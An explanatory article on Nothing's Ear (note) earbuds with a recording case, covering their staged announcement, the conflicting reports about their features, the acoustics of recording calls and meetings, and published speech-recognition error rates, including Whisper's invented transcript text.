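# Nothing's Ear (note) earbuds, which record and transcribe conversations

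## What Nothing has shown and what it has not said

The Ear (note) is a pair of wireless earbuds whose charging case doubles as a voice recorder. An app transcribes the recordings, then produces summaries and to-do lists. The maker, Nothing, plans to launch it on 8 December 2026. As of 6 December, nobody outside the company had published a test, so nearly everything known about the product comes from Nothing's statements and one demonstration to Bloomberg.

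Nothing is based in London and makes phones and earbuds, according to HotHardware's *Nothing's New $99 Ear 3a Earbuds Can Record Calls And Audio*. Its chief executive, Carl Pei, co-founded the phone maker OnePlus, left it in September 2020 and then formed Nothing, according to Digital Trends' *Nothing’s Ear 1’s really are nothing like your usual true wireless earbuds*. Pei wrote in a November essay that "tens of millions" of the company's devices are in use, as quoted by Popa (2026) in *Nothing’s first AI device ships in December as a tool for work*. About a year before that essay, Nothing announced plans for "AI-native" devices, meaning products with AI as their starting point, and the Ear (note) is the first of these.

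The charging case for Nothing's Ear (note) earbuds has microphones and buttons. Wireless earbuds have microphones for calls, but their case usually does little besides recharge them.

### One meeting, from button to summary

The Ear (note) case is an aluminium box with squared edges, clear windows and two physical buttons marked TALK and RECORD, according to *Nothing Ear (note)* (AndroidGuys, 2026). To record a meeting, the owner can put the case on the table and press RECORD. The earbuds can stay inside because the microphones that pick up the room are in the case (Keverenge, *Nothing's first AI-native device is the Ear note*, 2026). A light shows people nearby that a recording is running (Sayers, *Nothing's New Earbuds Aren't For Music*, 2026). *Nothing Unveils Ear Note Earbuds With Built-in AI Transcription* (Ubergizmo, 2026) reports that the device records without a connection to the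 owner's phone.

Afterwards the recording has to reach the Essential app, where Nothing wants owners to keep and search their recordings. None of these accounts describes how it gets there. Speech-recognition software then transcribes it. Gangwar (2026), in *Nothing's Essential app for Ear note*, relayed Nothing's description of two further outputs, a summary that shows who said what and a list of tasks from the conversation. If someone agreed to ring the removal firm, that should appear on the list. Weeks later, the owner should be able to ask the app what the group decided about the furniture instead of scrolling through the transcript.

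The earbuds themselves record phone calls, while the TALK button is for the owner's passing thoughts. Keverenge also reported that owners will be able to speak with several AI agents, including Nothing's own voice assistant. An AI agent is an AI system that can answer questions and also use software tools to take actions, such as adding a date to a calendar.

### How the news came out

Nothing released all this in pieces over about four weeks. Pei began on 4 November with the essay, posted on the social network X. Pei wrote that Nothing's first AI-native product would ship the following month, but said little else about it beyond "It has no new screen, and it couldn't have been an app." Popa noted that Pei gave no name, price or launch date, and that the only picture showed the dark corner of a rounded device. Pei spent most of the essay arguing against the industry's hunt for a single breakthrough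 AI gadget, and also named a problem to fix, the "context gap", meaning that AI models are capable but know little about a person's day. Schenck (2026), in *Nothing teases a mysterious ‘AI-native product’ launch for next month*, pointed to the word "new" and wondered whether the device would use a screen that people already own. That guess has held up well, since the app does so much of the work.

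On 10 November Nothing posted an eight-second clip on its community forum. In *Nothing’s mysterious upcoming device shows off a record button in new teaser*, McNeal (2026) described seeing the corner of a grey rectangular object, with what looked like a record button below a red and a green light. Sebastian Ingrosso, a Swedish DJ, then posted a photograph on X, without explanation, of a small screenless gadget lying between a laptop and a pair of Nothing's headphones. In *Nothing’s upcoming AI gadget just leaked, with two buttons and more mystery*, Mehta (2026) wrote on 19 November that the news site Android Authority had confirmed through its own sources that this was the device. Brightening the shadows in the photograph revealed the second button, marked TALK.

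Nothing announced the date the next day, 20 November, with the caption "Be present. It's noted." *Nothing schedules next AI hardware announcement for December 8* (Siddiqui, 2026) concluded from the clues so far that the product was a compact, screenless voice recorder, which describes the case but leaves out the earbuds. The company seems to have contributed to this mistake. The headline of *Nothing's new device to launch 8 December, but what is it?* (Henderson, 2026) ruled out a phone, headphones and a speaker, and *Nothing's AI Device* (Shams, 2026) attributed the denial to the company. Three days later the product turned out to include earbuds, so the denial can only have been true of the case.

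Bloomberg revealed the earbuds' name and main functions on 23 November in its account of Pei's demonstration. That day, Pei wrote on X that this was the first of many products in a "hardware context layer for AI", his term for hardware that gives AI systems information about the user's life. A video on 25 November showed the earbuds and case from most sides, including the charging port. Rao (2026) reported in *Nothing Ear note teaser shows off its earbuds and unique charging case* that the video's description promised Nothing's "best in-ear audio ever".

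Around 30 November, Nothing described the app in another post on X. The app will run on Android phones, iPhones and desktop computers, according to hearsay reported in Androidworld's Dutch article *Nothing brengt nieuwe Essential-app uit die gesprekken met AI omzet in taken*.

Little has come out since. Shams's article of 4 December is poor evidence of what Nothing had yet to announce, because it relies on what the company told the magazine T3 before the preview. It lists the name, price, specifications and countries of sale as unannounced, although the name had been public for eleven days. Gangwar's report of 1 December is a better guide to the other three.

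### Statements, sightings and guesses

Nothing's own pictures and the leaked photograph show the shape of the case, the two buttons and the lights. Most of the other details are the company's claims, including the sound quality, the microphones' reach of 16 feet (about five metres), the naming of speakers and the list of tasks. Pei also told Bloomberg that Nothing had consulted legal experts, obtained privacy certifications and set up a security team in London. Keverenge, who relayed this, did not name the certifications.

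An outside reporter has seen the device only at the demonstration, which many outlets have since described. Keverenge, Sayers, Ubergizmo and TechNode's *Nothing previews Ear (note) AI earbuds that record calls and meetings* (2026) all draw on the Bloomberg article, so together they count as one observation. None of the four mentions how accurate the transcript was, how many people were speaking or how noisy the room was. A working demonstration is decent evidence that the recording functions exist in some form, but hardly any evidence of how well they work in a real meeting.

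Commentators have supplied some details that Nothing has not. Sayers wrote that the earbuds are "seemingly" not meant for serious music listening, which is hard to reconcile with Nothing's boast about sound quality two days earlier, or with the support for Hi-Res Audio (a label for high-quality sound) that AndroidGuys listed. Sayers also wrote that transcription happens "right in your headphones". No statement from Nothing supports that, and Hall (2026) reported in *Nothing's first AI product isn't an app but it relies on one* that the Essential app will handle the AI processing of the audio.

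Reports conflict over which part of the product records phone calls. Keverenge and AndroidGuys say the earbuds record calls and the case records conversations in person. Rao, writing for the same site as Keverenge two days later, says both record calls. TechNode's account mentions both sets of microphones and both kinds of conversation in one sentence without matching them, which fits either version. Nothing's own statements do not settle the matter. Pei's post of 23 November, as Ubergizmo quoted it, is about making something people already wear intelligent. The later post on the app, as Gangwar relayed it, covers both calls and meetings but does not specify which part records which.

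The narrower version is safer because, on a call through earbuds, the other person's voice plays inside the owner's ear, where a microphone on the table cannot pick it up. Rao may have meant that the button on the case can start a recording that the earbuds make, or that the earbuds send the sound to the case for storage. The company has not confirmed either explanation.

Reports differ on what starts a recording, which matters especially to the other people in the room. AndroidGuys reported that recording "strictly requires a physical button press" and presented this as a privacy measure. Ubergizmo wrote of "automatic audio capture" and of earbuds that automatically transcribe what the wearer hears and says. Pei's remark that the product "works in the background" is consistent with either account. Ubergizmo's own list of confirmed functions includes recording on demand with the red button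 on the case, so "automatic" probably refers only to what happens after the press. But the same list includes hands-free voice control, and it is unclear from these accounts whether a spoken command can start a recording, which would be a large exception to the button requirement.

### What is still undisclosed

Two days before the launch, these basic facts about the product were still missing:

- The price. Pei had not settled it at the time of the preview, and Gangwar still had no figure on 1 December. Nothing's most expensive current earbuds sell for $149, according to AndroidGuys, but they are a weak guide to the price of a product with a recorder built into its case. AndroidGuys also took Pei's comments to mean that the AI features might need a subscription.

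- The day on which buyers can have one. Nothing calls 8 December a launch, and Pei's essay said that the product "ships" in December. Neither amounts to a delivery date. Siddiqui noted on 20 November that Nothing had not said whether to expect a full launch event or a smaller online announcement. Ubergizmo later reported that an event on the day would cover availability. The countries of sale are also unknown.

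- Battery life. Ubergizmo counted it among the missing specifications on 24 November, and the later reports add nothing. A buyer would need at least two numbers here: how long the earbuds can record a call, and how long the case can record a room while it also keeps the earbuds charged.

- Storage. A case that records away from the phone must have memory of its own, and no account gives its size. The earlier Ear (3a) earbuds have 32 megabytes, according to Android Central's *Nothing's new Ear 3a can record calls*, but that says nothing about the new case.

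- Languages. None of the reports on the preview or the app lists the languages that the software can transcribe. Nor do they mention what it does with a meeting that switches between two.

- The AI models. The reports do not identify the speech-recognition software that will write the transcripts or the language model that will write the summaries. Nothing has promised that the app will connect to other companies' AI tools, but as of 1 December it had not specified which, Gangwar wrote.

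- The place of processing. Hall's report that the app handles the AI work leaves the main point open, because an app can do such work on the phone itself or send the audio to a company's servers and fetch the result. In the first case the recording of the office-move meeting could stay on the owner's phone. In the second, a copy of four people's voices goes to a computer that none of them controls, and Nothing has not said whose computer that would be or how long the copy would stay there.

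## How the case and the earbuds capture sound

The software can only work with what the microphones pick up. The Ear (note) records dictated notes, phone calls and meetings, which are not equally hard to capture. A dictated note has one person speaking close to a microphone. A phone call has two voices, but the caller's voice reaches the earbuds as digital data, so it doesn't have to travel across a room. In a meeting, several people sit at different distances from the case, with noise from the ventilation and furniture, and they may talk over each other.

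### Phone calls

During a call through wireless earbuds, sound travels in two directions. The phone receives the caller's voice over the network and passes it to the earbuds by Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. Meanwhile the earbuds' microphones pick up the wearer's voice, and the earbuds send it to the phone. Both voices therefore pass through the earbuds as digital data, and earbuds with some memory can save the call like this:

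1. The phone opens a two-way audio link to the earbuds.
2. A chip in the earbud decodes the caller's voice and copies it before the tiny loudspeaker plays it.
3. The chip also copies the wearer's voice on its way out to the phone, usually after reducing the noise.
4. It lines up the two copies in time and either mixes them or keeps them as separate tracks.
5. It compresses the result and writes it to memory.
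6. Later, the earbuds send the file to an app on the phone.

Nothing has not published how the Ear (note) works, but its Ear (3a) earbuds, on sale since July 2026, behave much as this general method predicts. Their call recordings combine the wearer's voice, from six microphones, with the voices of everyone else on the line, according to BGR's *Here's What Makes The Nothing Ear 3a's New 'Audio Snapshot' Feature So Unique*. The earbuds can also save up to a minute of a podcast or song. SoundGuys' *I've been using Nothing's new Audio Snapshots to troll my friends* (2026) reported that this feature captures only what plays through the earbuds and nothing from the room, which is what copying a digital stream should produce. Johannsen (2026), in *Screenshots for your ears*, added that the earbuds cannot record the wearer alone either. Callers can hear the wearer, so the microphones work, and this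 looks like a limit that Nothing chose in software.

Noise reduction can make the wearer's voice clearer, but not the caller's. Android Authority's *Nothing Ear 3a launched with built-in audio recording, AI transcripts* (2026) listed three microphones in each Ear (3a) earbud. Normally, one faces outward to sample the surroundings, another faces the ear canal, and a third picks up speech. Software can compare their signals to estimate which part of the sound is noise and remove some of it. The more expensive Ear (3) earbuds also have a sensor that detects vibrations from the wearer's jaw, which street noise barely disturbs. If the caller is on a bad line in a train station, the recording will still include the station noise and the poor line quality.

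Phone operating systems mostly prevent apps from recording calls, which would otherwise seem simpler than using special earbuds. Android reserves direct access to call audio for system software, and Apple gives outside apps no access to the sound of an ordinary phone call. This is presumably because people let many apps use the microphone, and an app that could also tap calls could secretly record someone who had never installed it. Phone makers can still build call recording into their own system software, as Nothing did for some of its phones in October 2025, initially in eight countries, as Kamel (2025) reported in *Nothing Phone (3), Phone (3a) Series Gains Call Recording Feature*.

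Earbuds get around the restriction because a headset has to receive the caller's voice to work, and the phone's operating system can't control what the earbuds do with the sound. The companion app only imports the finished file, so it never needs access to the call. This is why BGR considered the feature particularly useful on phones without official call recording.

By the same reasoning, the choice of calling app should matter little, as long as the app sends its sound through the earbuds. The company says its Ear (3a) can record WhatsApp and FaceTime calls as well as cellular ones, according to Headphonecheck's *Nothing Ear (3a)*. As of 25 November, it had not said which apps the Ear (note) supports, according to GeekRadar's *Nothing’s Ear (note) case records the room. The earbuds handle the call* (2026). If the owner takes the call on the phone's loudspeaker, the earbuds receive none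 of the call's sound. The case could then record both people from the table, but the caller's voice would come through a small loudspeaker and pick up the room's echo.

### People around a table

The first problem for a microphone on a table is its distance from the person talking. Sound spreads out as it travels, so each doubling of that distance lowers the direct sound, which travels straight from mouth to microphone, by about 6 decibels. The decibel scale is logarithmic, so a drop of 10 decibels means a tenth of the power and a drop of 20 means a hundredth.

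According to Gangwar, Nothing expects the claimed 16-foot (4.9-metre) reach of the case's microphones, its "Super Mic", to make transcripts more accurate. Take one speaker who sits half a metre from the case and then moves to the edge of the claimed range:

20 × log10(4.9 / 0.5) ≈ 20 decibels

The direct sound of the voice now arrives with about a hundredth of its earlier power. The case can amplify the recording to compensate, but that amplifies the background noise equally, so the margin between voice and noise, which is what matters, stays the same. The table below assumes a voice of 60 decibels at one metre, typical of ordinary conversation, and 40 decibels of background noise, roughly that of a quiet office.

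| Distance from mouth to case | Direct voice | Margin over the background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 m (held near the mouth) | 76 dB | 36 dB |
| 0.5 m | 66 dB | 26 dB |
| 1 m | 60 dB | 20 dB |
| 2 m | 54 dB | 14 dB |
| 4.9 m (16 feet) | 46 dB | 6 dB |

The top row shows the distance at which Nothing's earlier case microphones were meant to work. For the Ear (3), the company recommended holding the case no more than six inches from the mouth, according to *Nothing wants you to talk to your earbuds’ charging case*. A voice is about 30 decibels quieter at 16 feet than at six inches. The company describes the new Super Mic as upgraded but has not explained what it changed.

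The bottom row is irrelevant to many meetings. If four colleagues plan an office move around a table with the case in the middle, each sits about a metre from it and the margin is comfortable. The claim matters in a lecture, at a long boardroom table, or when a colleague gets up to draw the new floor plan on a whiteboard.

Echo makes the far speaker harder to understand, in a way that the table leaves out. Walls, ceiling and furniture reflect the voice, and the reflections fill the room fairly evenly, while the direct sound keeps weakening with distance. At some distance the two are equally strong. A standard estimate of this distance, in metres, is 0.057 times the square root of the room's volume divided by its reverberation time, which is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels. For a meeting room of 90 cubic metres with a reverberation time of half a second, the result is about 0.8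 metres. At 4.9 metres, the reflections are then about 16 decibels stronger than the direct voice. (The estimate treats the speaker as sending sound equally in all directions. Someone who faces the case does somewhat better.)

In this example, the person at the whiteboard sounds only about 5 decibels quieter, not 20, because reflections keep the total loudness up. Reflections that arrive within about a twentieth of a second help, because they reinforce the same speech sound. Later ones smear the end of one syllable over the beginning of the next. So a recording can be loud enough throughout and still be hard for both people and software to understand.

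When two people speak at once, each microphone records the sum of their voices, and a filter that separates speech from noise can't separate them because both are speech. The closer voice usually dominates the recording. If the person next to the case mutters while the colleague at the whiteboard gives the date of the move, the date may be lost.

### How several microphones favour one direction

A device with two or more microphones can partly make up for distance and noise through beamforming, which combines the microphones' signals to favour sound from one direction. Suppose the case has two microphones 4 centimetres apart. A voice in line with both reaches the nearer one about 0.12 milliseconds before the other, while a voice from the side reaches both at the same time. If the software delays the first signal by 0.12 milliseconds and adds it to the second, the two copies of the in-line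 voice line up and make it stronger. Sound from other directions lines up less well and partly cancels. The software can favour a different direction by changing the delay, without moving the microphones.

The gain is useful but modest. Adding the signals of two microphones raises a voice by about 3 decibels relative to random noise that is unrelated between the two. More sophisticated ways of combining two closely spaced microphones can in theory gain about 6 decibels against noise that comes evenly from all sides, which is less than a third of the 20 decibels in the calculation above. More microphones would help, but Nothing has not disclosed how many the new case has.

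During a call, the software can favour one voice and suppress everything else, but in a meeting the voice it needs to pick up keeps changing direction. If it focuses on one speaker, it will weaken the voice of anyone who interrupts from the other side. It therefore has to switch quickly, compute several beams at once, or use a wider beam, which is less effective.

The 16-foot range is not very informative by itself, because almost any working microphone, including the one in a phone, captures some sound from that distance. A useful claim would include the size and echo of the room, the noise level, the number of speakers, and how many words the software got wrong. The company has published none of these details. GeekRadar gave the example of a transcript that reads "fifty" when the speaker said "fifteen", an error that could occur even if the range claim were true.

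### The Talk button on the Ear (3)

Nothing first put microphones in a charging case with the Ear (3), which it released in September 2025. Nothing promised in its launch statement that the case's two microphones would cut through surrounding noise of up to 95 decibels. Dezeen's *Nothing launches Ear (3) headphones with "Super Mic" for calls*, written for Nothing as part of a paid partnership, compared that level to a jackhammer 15 metres away.

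That case was a remote microphone, and the phone did any recording. Gizmodo's *Nothing Ear 3 Review* explained that the sound went from the case to an earbud by Bluetooth and from there to the phone. The owner therefore had to wear at least one earbud, according to SoundGuys' *Nothing Ear (3) review* (2026). Super Mic worked with Zoom, Teams and WhatsApp calls, but SoundGuys found that it failed with camera apps that do not let the user choose a microphone. The Ear (note) case is a much bigger change than adding a button, because it is supposed to record by itself and so also needs enough processing power to handle the sound.

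The TALK button on the Ear (3)'s case worked differently during and outside calls. During a call, holding it switched the microphones picking up the owner's voice from those in the earbuds to those in the case, and letting go switched them back. A double press kept the case microphones on until the next single press, according to Nothing's *What does the TALK button on the charging case do?*. Outside a call, holding the button for more than half a second started a voice note and turned on a yellow light on a Nothing phone with Essential Space, the company's app for saved notes. On other phones, it opened the voice assistant and turned on a green light, according to Nothing's *What can the TALK button on the Ear (3) charging case be used for?*.

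The picture in Diaz's *The Ear Note is Nothing's screenless AI recording device* (2026) shows that the new case has a record button separate from the much larger TALK button. Owners no longer have to rely on a double press, which they might get wrong, to record a long meeting. Nothing has not explained whether pressing TALK during a call still switches microphones, as it does on the Ear (3), or whether it now also saves a note.

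Reviewers disagreed about how good the Ear (3)'s case microphones were. Gizmodo's reviewer, the harshest, recorded a voice memo through the case while playing music from a laptop about a foot away, and Super Mic blended the voice and the music into a muddle. Subway noise at the same volume and distance gave a similar result. The case did better on a Manhattan street, next to construction work, and in a restaurant with music playing, but the voice sounded choppy at times, and the reviewer preferred the built-in microphone of an iPhone 13. The reviewer asked Nothing about the problem but had no explanation by publication, so the unit may have been faulty.

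SoundGuys had a similar complaint. Its reviewer heard less clipping (the harsh distortion of an overloaded signal) than with the earbud microphones, but found the voice just as muffled and robotic. When the noise reduction took effect, the voice sounded as if it were coming through a pillow. SoundGuys published its samples from an office, a street, wind and an echoing room, so readers can judge the quality for themselves.

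Other reviewers liked the case's microphone more. Stuff's *The Nothing Ear 3 puts a smart new twist on the charging case* called it effective. TechRadar's reviewer reported after four days that callers found the case "definitely better" than the earbuds, but the reviewer heard no notable difference between recordings made with each. The test site Rtings's *Nothing Ear (3) Headphones Review* (2026) judged that Super Mic captured higher-fidelity audio than the earbuds, but found holding up a square case inconvenient.

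These verdicts are hard to reconcile completely, though some of the difference probably comes from what each reviewer compared the case with. An iPhone held close is harder to beat than an earbud several inches from the mouth. The verdicts are also only indirect evidence about the Ear (note), because the reviewers were judging one person's voice on calls and in memos, and none of them reported a test with people seated around the case. Gizmodo found that the case picked up other people talking nearby, even where it filtered out music or construction noise. That is a defect on a call, but it is mildly encouraging for meetings, where the other voices need to be recorded. It also suggests that people at the next table in a café will end up in the recording.

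The old case did best at dictation. SoundGuys' reviewer was unimpressed by the calls but thought that Super Mic "genuinely excels" at voice memos, because pressing a button on the case was quicker than finding pen and paper. When one person speaks from a few inches away, neither distance nor overlapping speech is much of a problem, and a muffled voice can still be clear enough to understand. Of the three uses Nothing intends for the Ear (note), dictation has the best evidence behind it.

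### Two hours in 32 megabytes

Nothing left the case microphones out of the Ear (3a), and Johannsen did not miss them. It put memory in the earbuds instead, so that they could record by themselves. The Ear (note) has microphones in the case, like the Ear (3), and can also record by itself, like the Ear (3a).

The wearer starts an Ear (3a) recording by pinching both stems. During a call, both people hear an announcement, and SoundGuys found that recording begins only after the chime ends. For a podcast or song, the saved clip can begin up to 30 seconds before the pinch, because the earbuds keep saving the latest sound to a temporary store and overwriting it. Johannsen noted that this uses more battery. None of the previews mentions such a store in the Ear (note). Adding one to a microphone that listens to a room would be significant, because the case would then hold speech from before anyone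 pressed the button.

Call recording seems to work. Gizmodo's *Nothing Ear 3a Review* found that the earbuds captured one short conversation well and that Nothing's best transcription model transcribed it accurately. Headphonecheck described the recordings as impressively high in quality, but found that loud surroundings could make the wearer's own voice harder to understand.

The 32 megabytes of memory are probably in the earbuds, not in the charging case as Gizmodo reported. SoundGuys' *Nothing's new $99 earbuds include a really clever trick for recording calls* (2026) and Android Authority both gave the figure as 16 megabytes in each earbud, which makes more sense for a product that records while its case is in a pocket.

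Thirty-two megabytes is very little for two hours of sound. It comes to 256 million bits, and two hours is 7,200 seconds:

256,000,000 bits / 7,200 seconds ≈ 36,000 bits per second

So the earbuds can store at most about 36 kilobits per second of audio, assuming that they send nothing to the phone while recording. That assumption looks sound, since Android Authority and SoundGuys both give two hours as the limit before the earbuds have to sync. If the earbuds store the caller and the wearer as separate tracks, each voice gets half of that, or about 18 kilobits per second.

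Uncompressed speech needs far more. A common format for speech software stores 16,000 measurements of the sound wave each second as 16-bit numbers, or 256 kilobits a second for a single channel. That rate would fill the memory in under 17 minutes, so the Ear (3a) must compress the sound to about a seventh of that size or less.

Compression on this scale permanently discards information, though the software tries to remove what a listener would miss least and keep what makes speech intelligible. For one clear voice, 36 kilobits a second is enough for good modern speech compression, and the damage to a transcript should be small. Background noise and overlapping voices increase the risk because they are harder to describe compactly and use up capacity that the main voice needs. The faint high-frequency hiss that separates an "s" from an "f" is easily lost. Names and numbers are most prone to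 errors because the rest of the sentence often gives no clue to the right one. A call has also been compressed twice before the earbuds save it, once on the phone network or in the calling app and again over Bluetooth, and each round can add errors.

Reviewers' experience fits this reasonably well. Johannsen found that short clips sounded more muffled than the original even at the better of two quality settings, but that everything remained understandable. Gizmodo's reviewer tried the three transcription models on clips from online videos, and only the best one got the name "Christopher Mintz-Plasse" right. The recording must have preserved enough of the name for that model to recognise it, perhaps helped by the actor's fame, so the weaker software was a bigger problem there than the compression. However, the short clips may use a higher rate than the calls, so this does not show how clearly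 a surname would be recorded in a two-hour phone call.

Johannsen and Headphonecheck both mention that the app exports recordings as WAV files, a format that usually holds uncompressed sound. This doesn't guarantee good quality, because converting a compressed recording to WAV makes the file bigger without restoring the discarded detail.

The Ear (note) case has more room for memory than an earbud does. One gigabyte, a small amount for a phone, would hold almost nine hours of uncompressed single-channel speech. The company might still compress the recordings to speed up their transfer to the phone. An hour of uncompressed speech is about 115 megabytes, which would take about 15 minutes to send over a Bluetooth connection that manages one megabit a second. If the audio were compressed to 36 kilobits a second, the same hour would take about two minutes.

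## Turning the recording into a transcript with names

Once a recording reaches the Essential app, software has to write down the words and work out who said them. A system can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other. The company has not yet named its software, so the best guide is how the leading systems of 2026 handle recordings like those the case will make.

### From sound to words

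A typical speech recording consists of about 16,000 measurements a second. Speech recognition software first cuts these into overlapping slices, each about a fortieth of a second long, and calculates how much energy each slice contains at different frequencies. The result resembles a picture, with time running across and frequency running up. A vowel appears as a few horizontal bands, and an "s" as a smudge near the top.

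Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022 and which many products still use, then applies two neural networks. The encoder converts the picture into lists of numbers that describe the sounds. The decoder produces the text one piece (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every piece in its vocabulary, given the sounds and the text so far, and usually outputs the most likely one. Whisper handles 30 seconds of audio at a time, so it processes a meeting in sections.

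The words already transcribed matter most when the sound is unclear. If a colleague mumbles a date after "the lease ends on the", "fifteenth" is far more likely to come next than "fiftieth" because no month has fifty days.

### What an error rate counts

The standard score for a transcript is its word error rate. A scorer compares the transcript with a correct text and counts the substitutions (wrong words), deletions (missing words) and insertions (extra words):

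word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Suppose a colleague says "we will not ship on the fifteenth" and the transcript leaves out "not". That is one deletion in seven words:

(0 + 1 + 0) / 7 ≈ 14%

The sentence now means the opposite of what the colleague said. If the software had dropped "the" instead, the score would have been the same, but the meaning would not have changed.

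Because the score treats all words equally, it can also hide errors in names. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues tested eleven live dictation systems in October and November 2026. On the English messages, Deepgram's Nova-3 got 81% of the words in names right, compared with 91% of other words. Names made up so few of the words (183 of 10,776) that this gap raised its overall error rate by only about 0.2 percentage points. The other ten systems also did worse on names, but by margins small enough to be due to chance. The team works for a dictation company, and one member read all the messages aloud, so the test covers only one voice.

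Scoring rules differ too. Mansoor and colleagues counted "seven" as an error where the correct text had "7", while most benchmarks convert numbers to a common form before scoring. A difference of a point or two between scores from different tests therefore means little, but the gap between scores on ordinary benchmarks and scores on meetings is much bigger.

### Scores from meetings

ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 came first in a 2026 ranking reported by The Decoder, with a word error rate of 2.3%, or about one error in 43 words. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (Vispute, Mishra and Saxena, 2026) tested Scribe v2 on office meetings and found an error rate of 30.4%, or nearly one error in three words. It was still the most accurate of the seven recognisers tested.

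Vispute and colleagues used 129 meetings from a public collection called NOTSOFAR. The meetings total 13.3 hours and involve twelve people in changing groups of three to seven. About 30% of the speech overlapped. Each system received the sound from a single device in the room, which is close to what a case on a table would record. The meetings are slightly artificial. Each lasts about six minutes, and a professional actor steers the conversation around a topic, according to *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025). Vispute and colleagues also tested the systems on the same recordings with added noise, and on two long dinner parties that an earlier project had recorded in people's homes.

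*MS-Bench* (He, Zi and colleagues, 2026) presents a more varied test of 32.7 hours, mostly in Chinese and English. It includes meetings, podcasts, dinner parties and conversations in cars, with two to fourteen speakers. The best of the seven systems tested had a word error rate of 22.5%.

Both studies mix several difficulties together. To isolate the effect of the room, *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026) recorded 15 people reading sentences in an echo-free chamber, then simulated how the recordings would sound in 14 furnished rooms, on average about four metres from the microphone. The table gives the range across the 15 leading systems in that test, alongside the ranges from the other two studies.

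| Recordings | Study | Word error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read sentences, no echo or noise | Saini and colleagues | 3.8–5.4% |
| The same sentences across a room, little noise | Saini and colleagues | 6.7–15.1% |
| The same sentences across a room, heavy noise | Saini and colleagues | 28.4–57.0% |
| Office meetings | Vispute and colleagues | 30.4–39.3% |
| Office meetings with added noise | Vispute and colleagues | 35.8–50.3% |
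| Dinner parties | Vispute and colleagues | 35.0–82.9% |
| Mixed conversations | He and colleagues | 22.5–40.0% |

"Little noise" means that the voice was at least 14 decibels above the background. Saini and colleagues count a voice's reflections as part of the voice, so even someone 16 feet from the case in a quiet office would probably fall into this category. With little noise, the average was 10.1%, up from 4.4% without the room. In heavy noise, which a café could easily have, the voice was at most 6 decibels above the background and the average was 41.3%.

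A study by He and colleagues compared parts of the same recordings where only one person was talking with parts where somebody else was also talking at least half the time. The word-recognition error rate was 27 to 39 percentage points higher when people talked over each other, depending on the system. So if four colleagues plan an office move around a small table, their interruptions will probably cause more transcription errors than their distance from the case.

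There are reasons to expect better than 30% from a calm meeting. People who take turns avoid most of the overlap. The scoring also penalizes overlap heavily, because a transcript can lose points for putting two simultaneous sentences in a different order from the correct text. And Vispute and colleagues deliberately gave the systems one channel of sound, while the Ear (note) case may be able to combine several microphones. But these reasons don't make 2 or 3% a realistic expectation for a meeting.

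### Accents, languages and quiet voices

The error rate for one person in a conversation can be very different from the average. Mansoor and colleagues found that most systems stayed below 10% on European languages and Mandarin, but all eleven systems had error rates between 49% and 62% on Emirati Arabic. Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, so some of these errors may be acceptable alternatives, and the test had only 20 clips of each dialect. Still, every system did so badly that the company could not fix the problem by switching suppliers.

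Training on suitable recordings can help. Tipaksorn, Thatphithakkul and colleagues (2025) recorded 114 hours of three-person conversations in Thai for *LOTUSDIS*, with microphones between 12 centimetres and 10 metres away. Further training on these conversations reduced the word error rate of a Thai version of Whisper from 64.3% to 38.3%, which is still more than one error for every three words.

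These studies offer only indirect evidence about accents within English. Thirteen of the 15 readers in the test by Saini and colleagues were not native speakers, and the leading systems still averaged 4.4% on the clean recordings, which is encouraging. However, the team did not compare native with non-native readers, and it had discarded 26% of the original recordings for mispronunciations, hesitations and other faults, which probably removed some of the hardest accented speech.

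Some transcription systems handle soft voices much worse than others. Mansoor and colleagues used recordings of 107 people who read the same passage normally and in a whisper. The error rate of Zoom's Scribe rose from 0.9% for normal reading to 25.0% for whispering, mostly because it left words out. The error rate of OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe rose from 1.3% to 2.1%. Both would do very well in a test that used only normal reading. Whispering is only a rough stand-in for an illness or injury that weakens the voice, but the result suggests that the choice of software could determine whether such a person's words appear in the transcript.

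Long pauses cause a different kind of error, and the best-known evidence comes from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

### Sentences nobody said

In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from a research collection of speech by people with and without aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. The researchers judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for example because they described violence. In one clip, a speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added a "terror knife" and the killing of several people. Inventions were more common for speakers who paused longer.

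*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) attributes Whisper's invented words to its decoder, which learned to produce fluent text and falls back on phrases common in its training when the audio contains little evidence of speech. On 42 clips of faint room noise, the large-v3 version of Whisper produced words for 62%, down from 86% for the earlier large-v2. With music, both versions produced words almost every time. The inventions are often stock phrases such as "thank you for watching", which a reader can spot, but an invented "thank you" or "okay" would be much harder to notice in the transcript of a business meeting.

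The word error rate is a poor way to detect this fault. It divides the number of errors by the number of words spoken, so it can't be calculated for silence, as *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) also points out. Over a whole recording, a short stretch of invented text barely changes the score. Invented text is obvious from the score only in extreme cases. In heavy noise, the smallest versions of Whisper that Saini and colleagues tested had error rates of 117% and 137% because they added so many words.

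Later products have reduced the problem but not ended it. OpenAI said that a transcription model from December 2025 produced 89% fewer inventions than its first hosted Whisper model, whisper-1, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases new models for its Realtime API*. In a small outside test, Mansoor and colleagues played ten clips without speech to whisper-1, which produced text for all ten, and to another newer OpenAI model, GPT-Realtime-Whisper, which produced none.

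Other recent systems did worse. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reported that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for about 25% of noise-only files, and that a third recogniser did so for 29%. In *HALAS* (2026), a hand-marked collection of invented text, all the modern recognisers invented something in 21% to 44% of the utterances. These rates depend heavily on the audio, so they don't predict how often a recogniser would invent text in an ordinary meeting. Zolkepli's search of real recordings is a better guide. In 235 of 8,000 clips from a collection of meetings (2.9%), a recogniser repeated itself at length or produced words where a speech detector found no speech.

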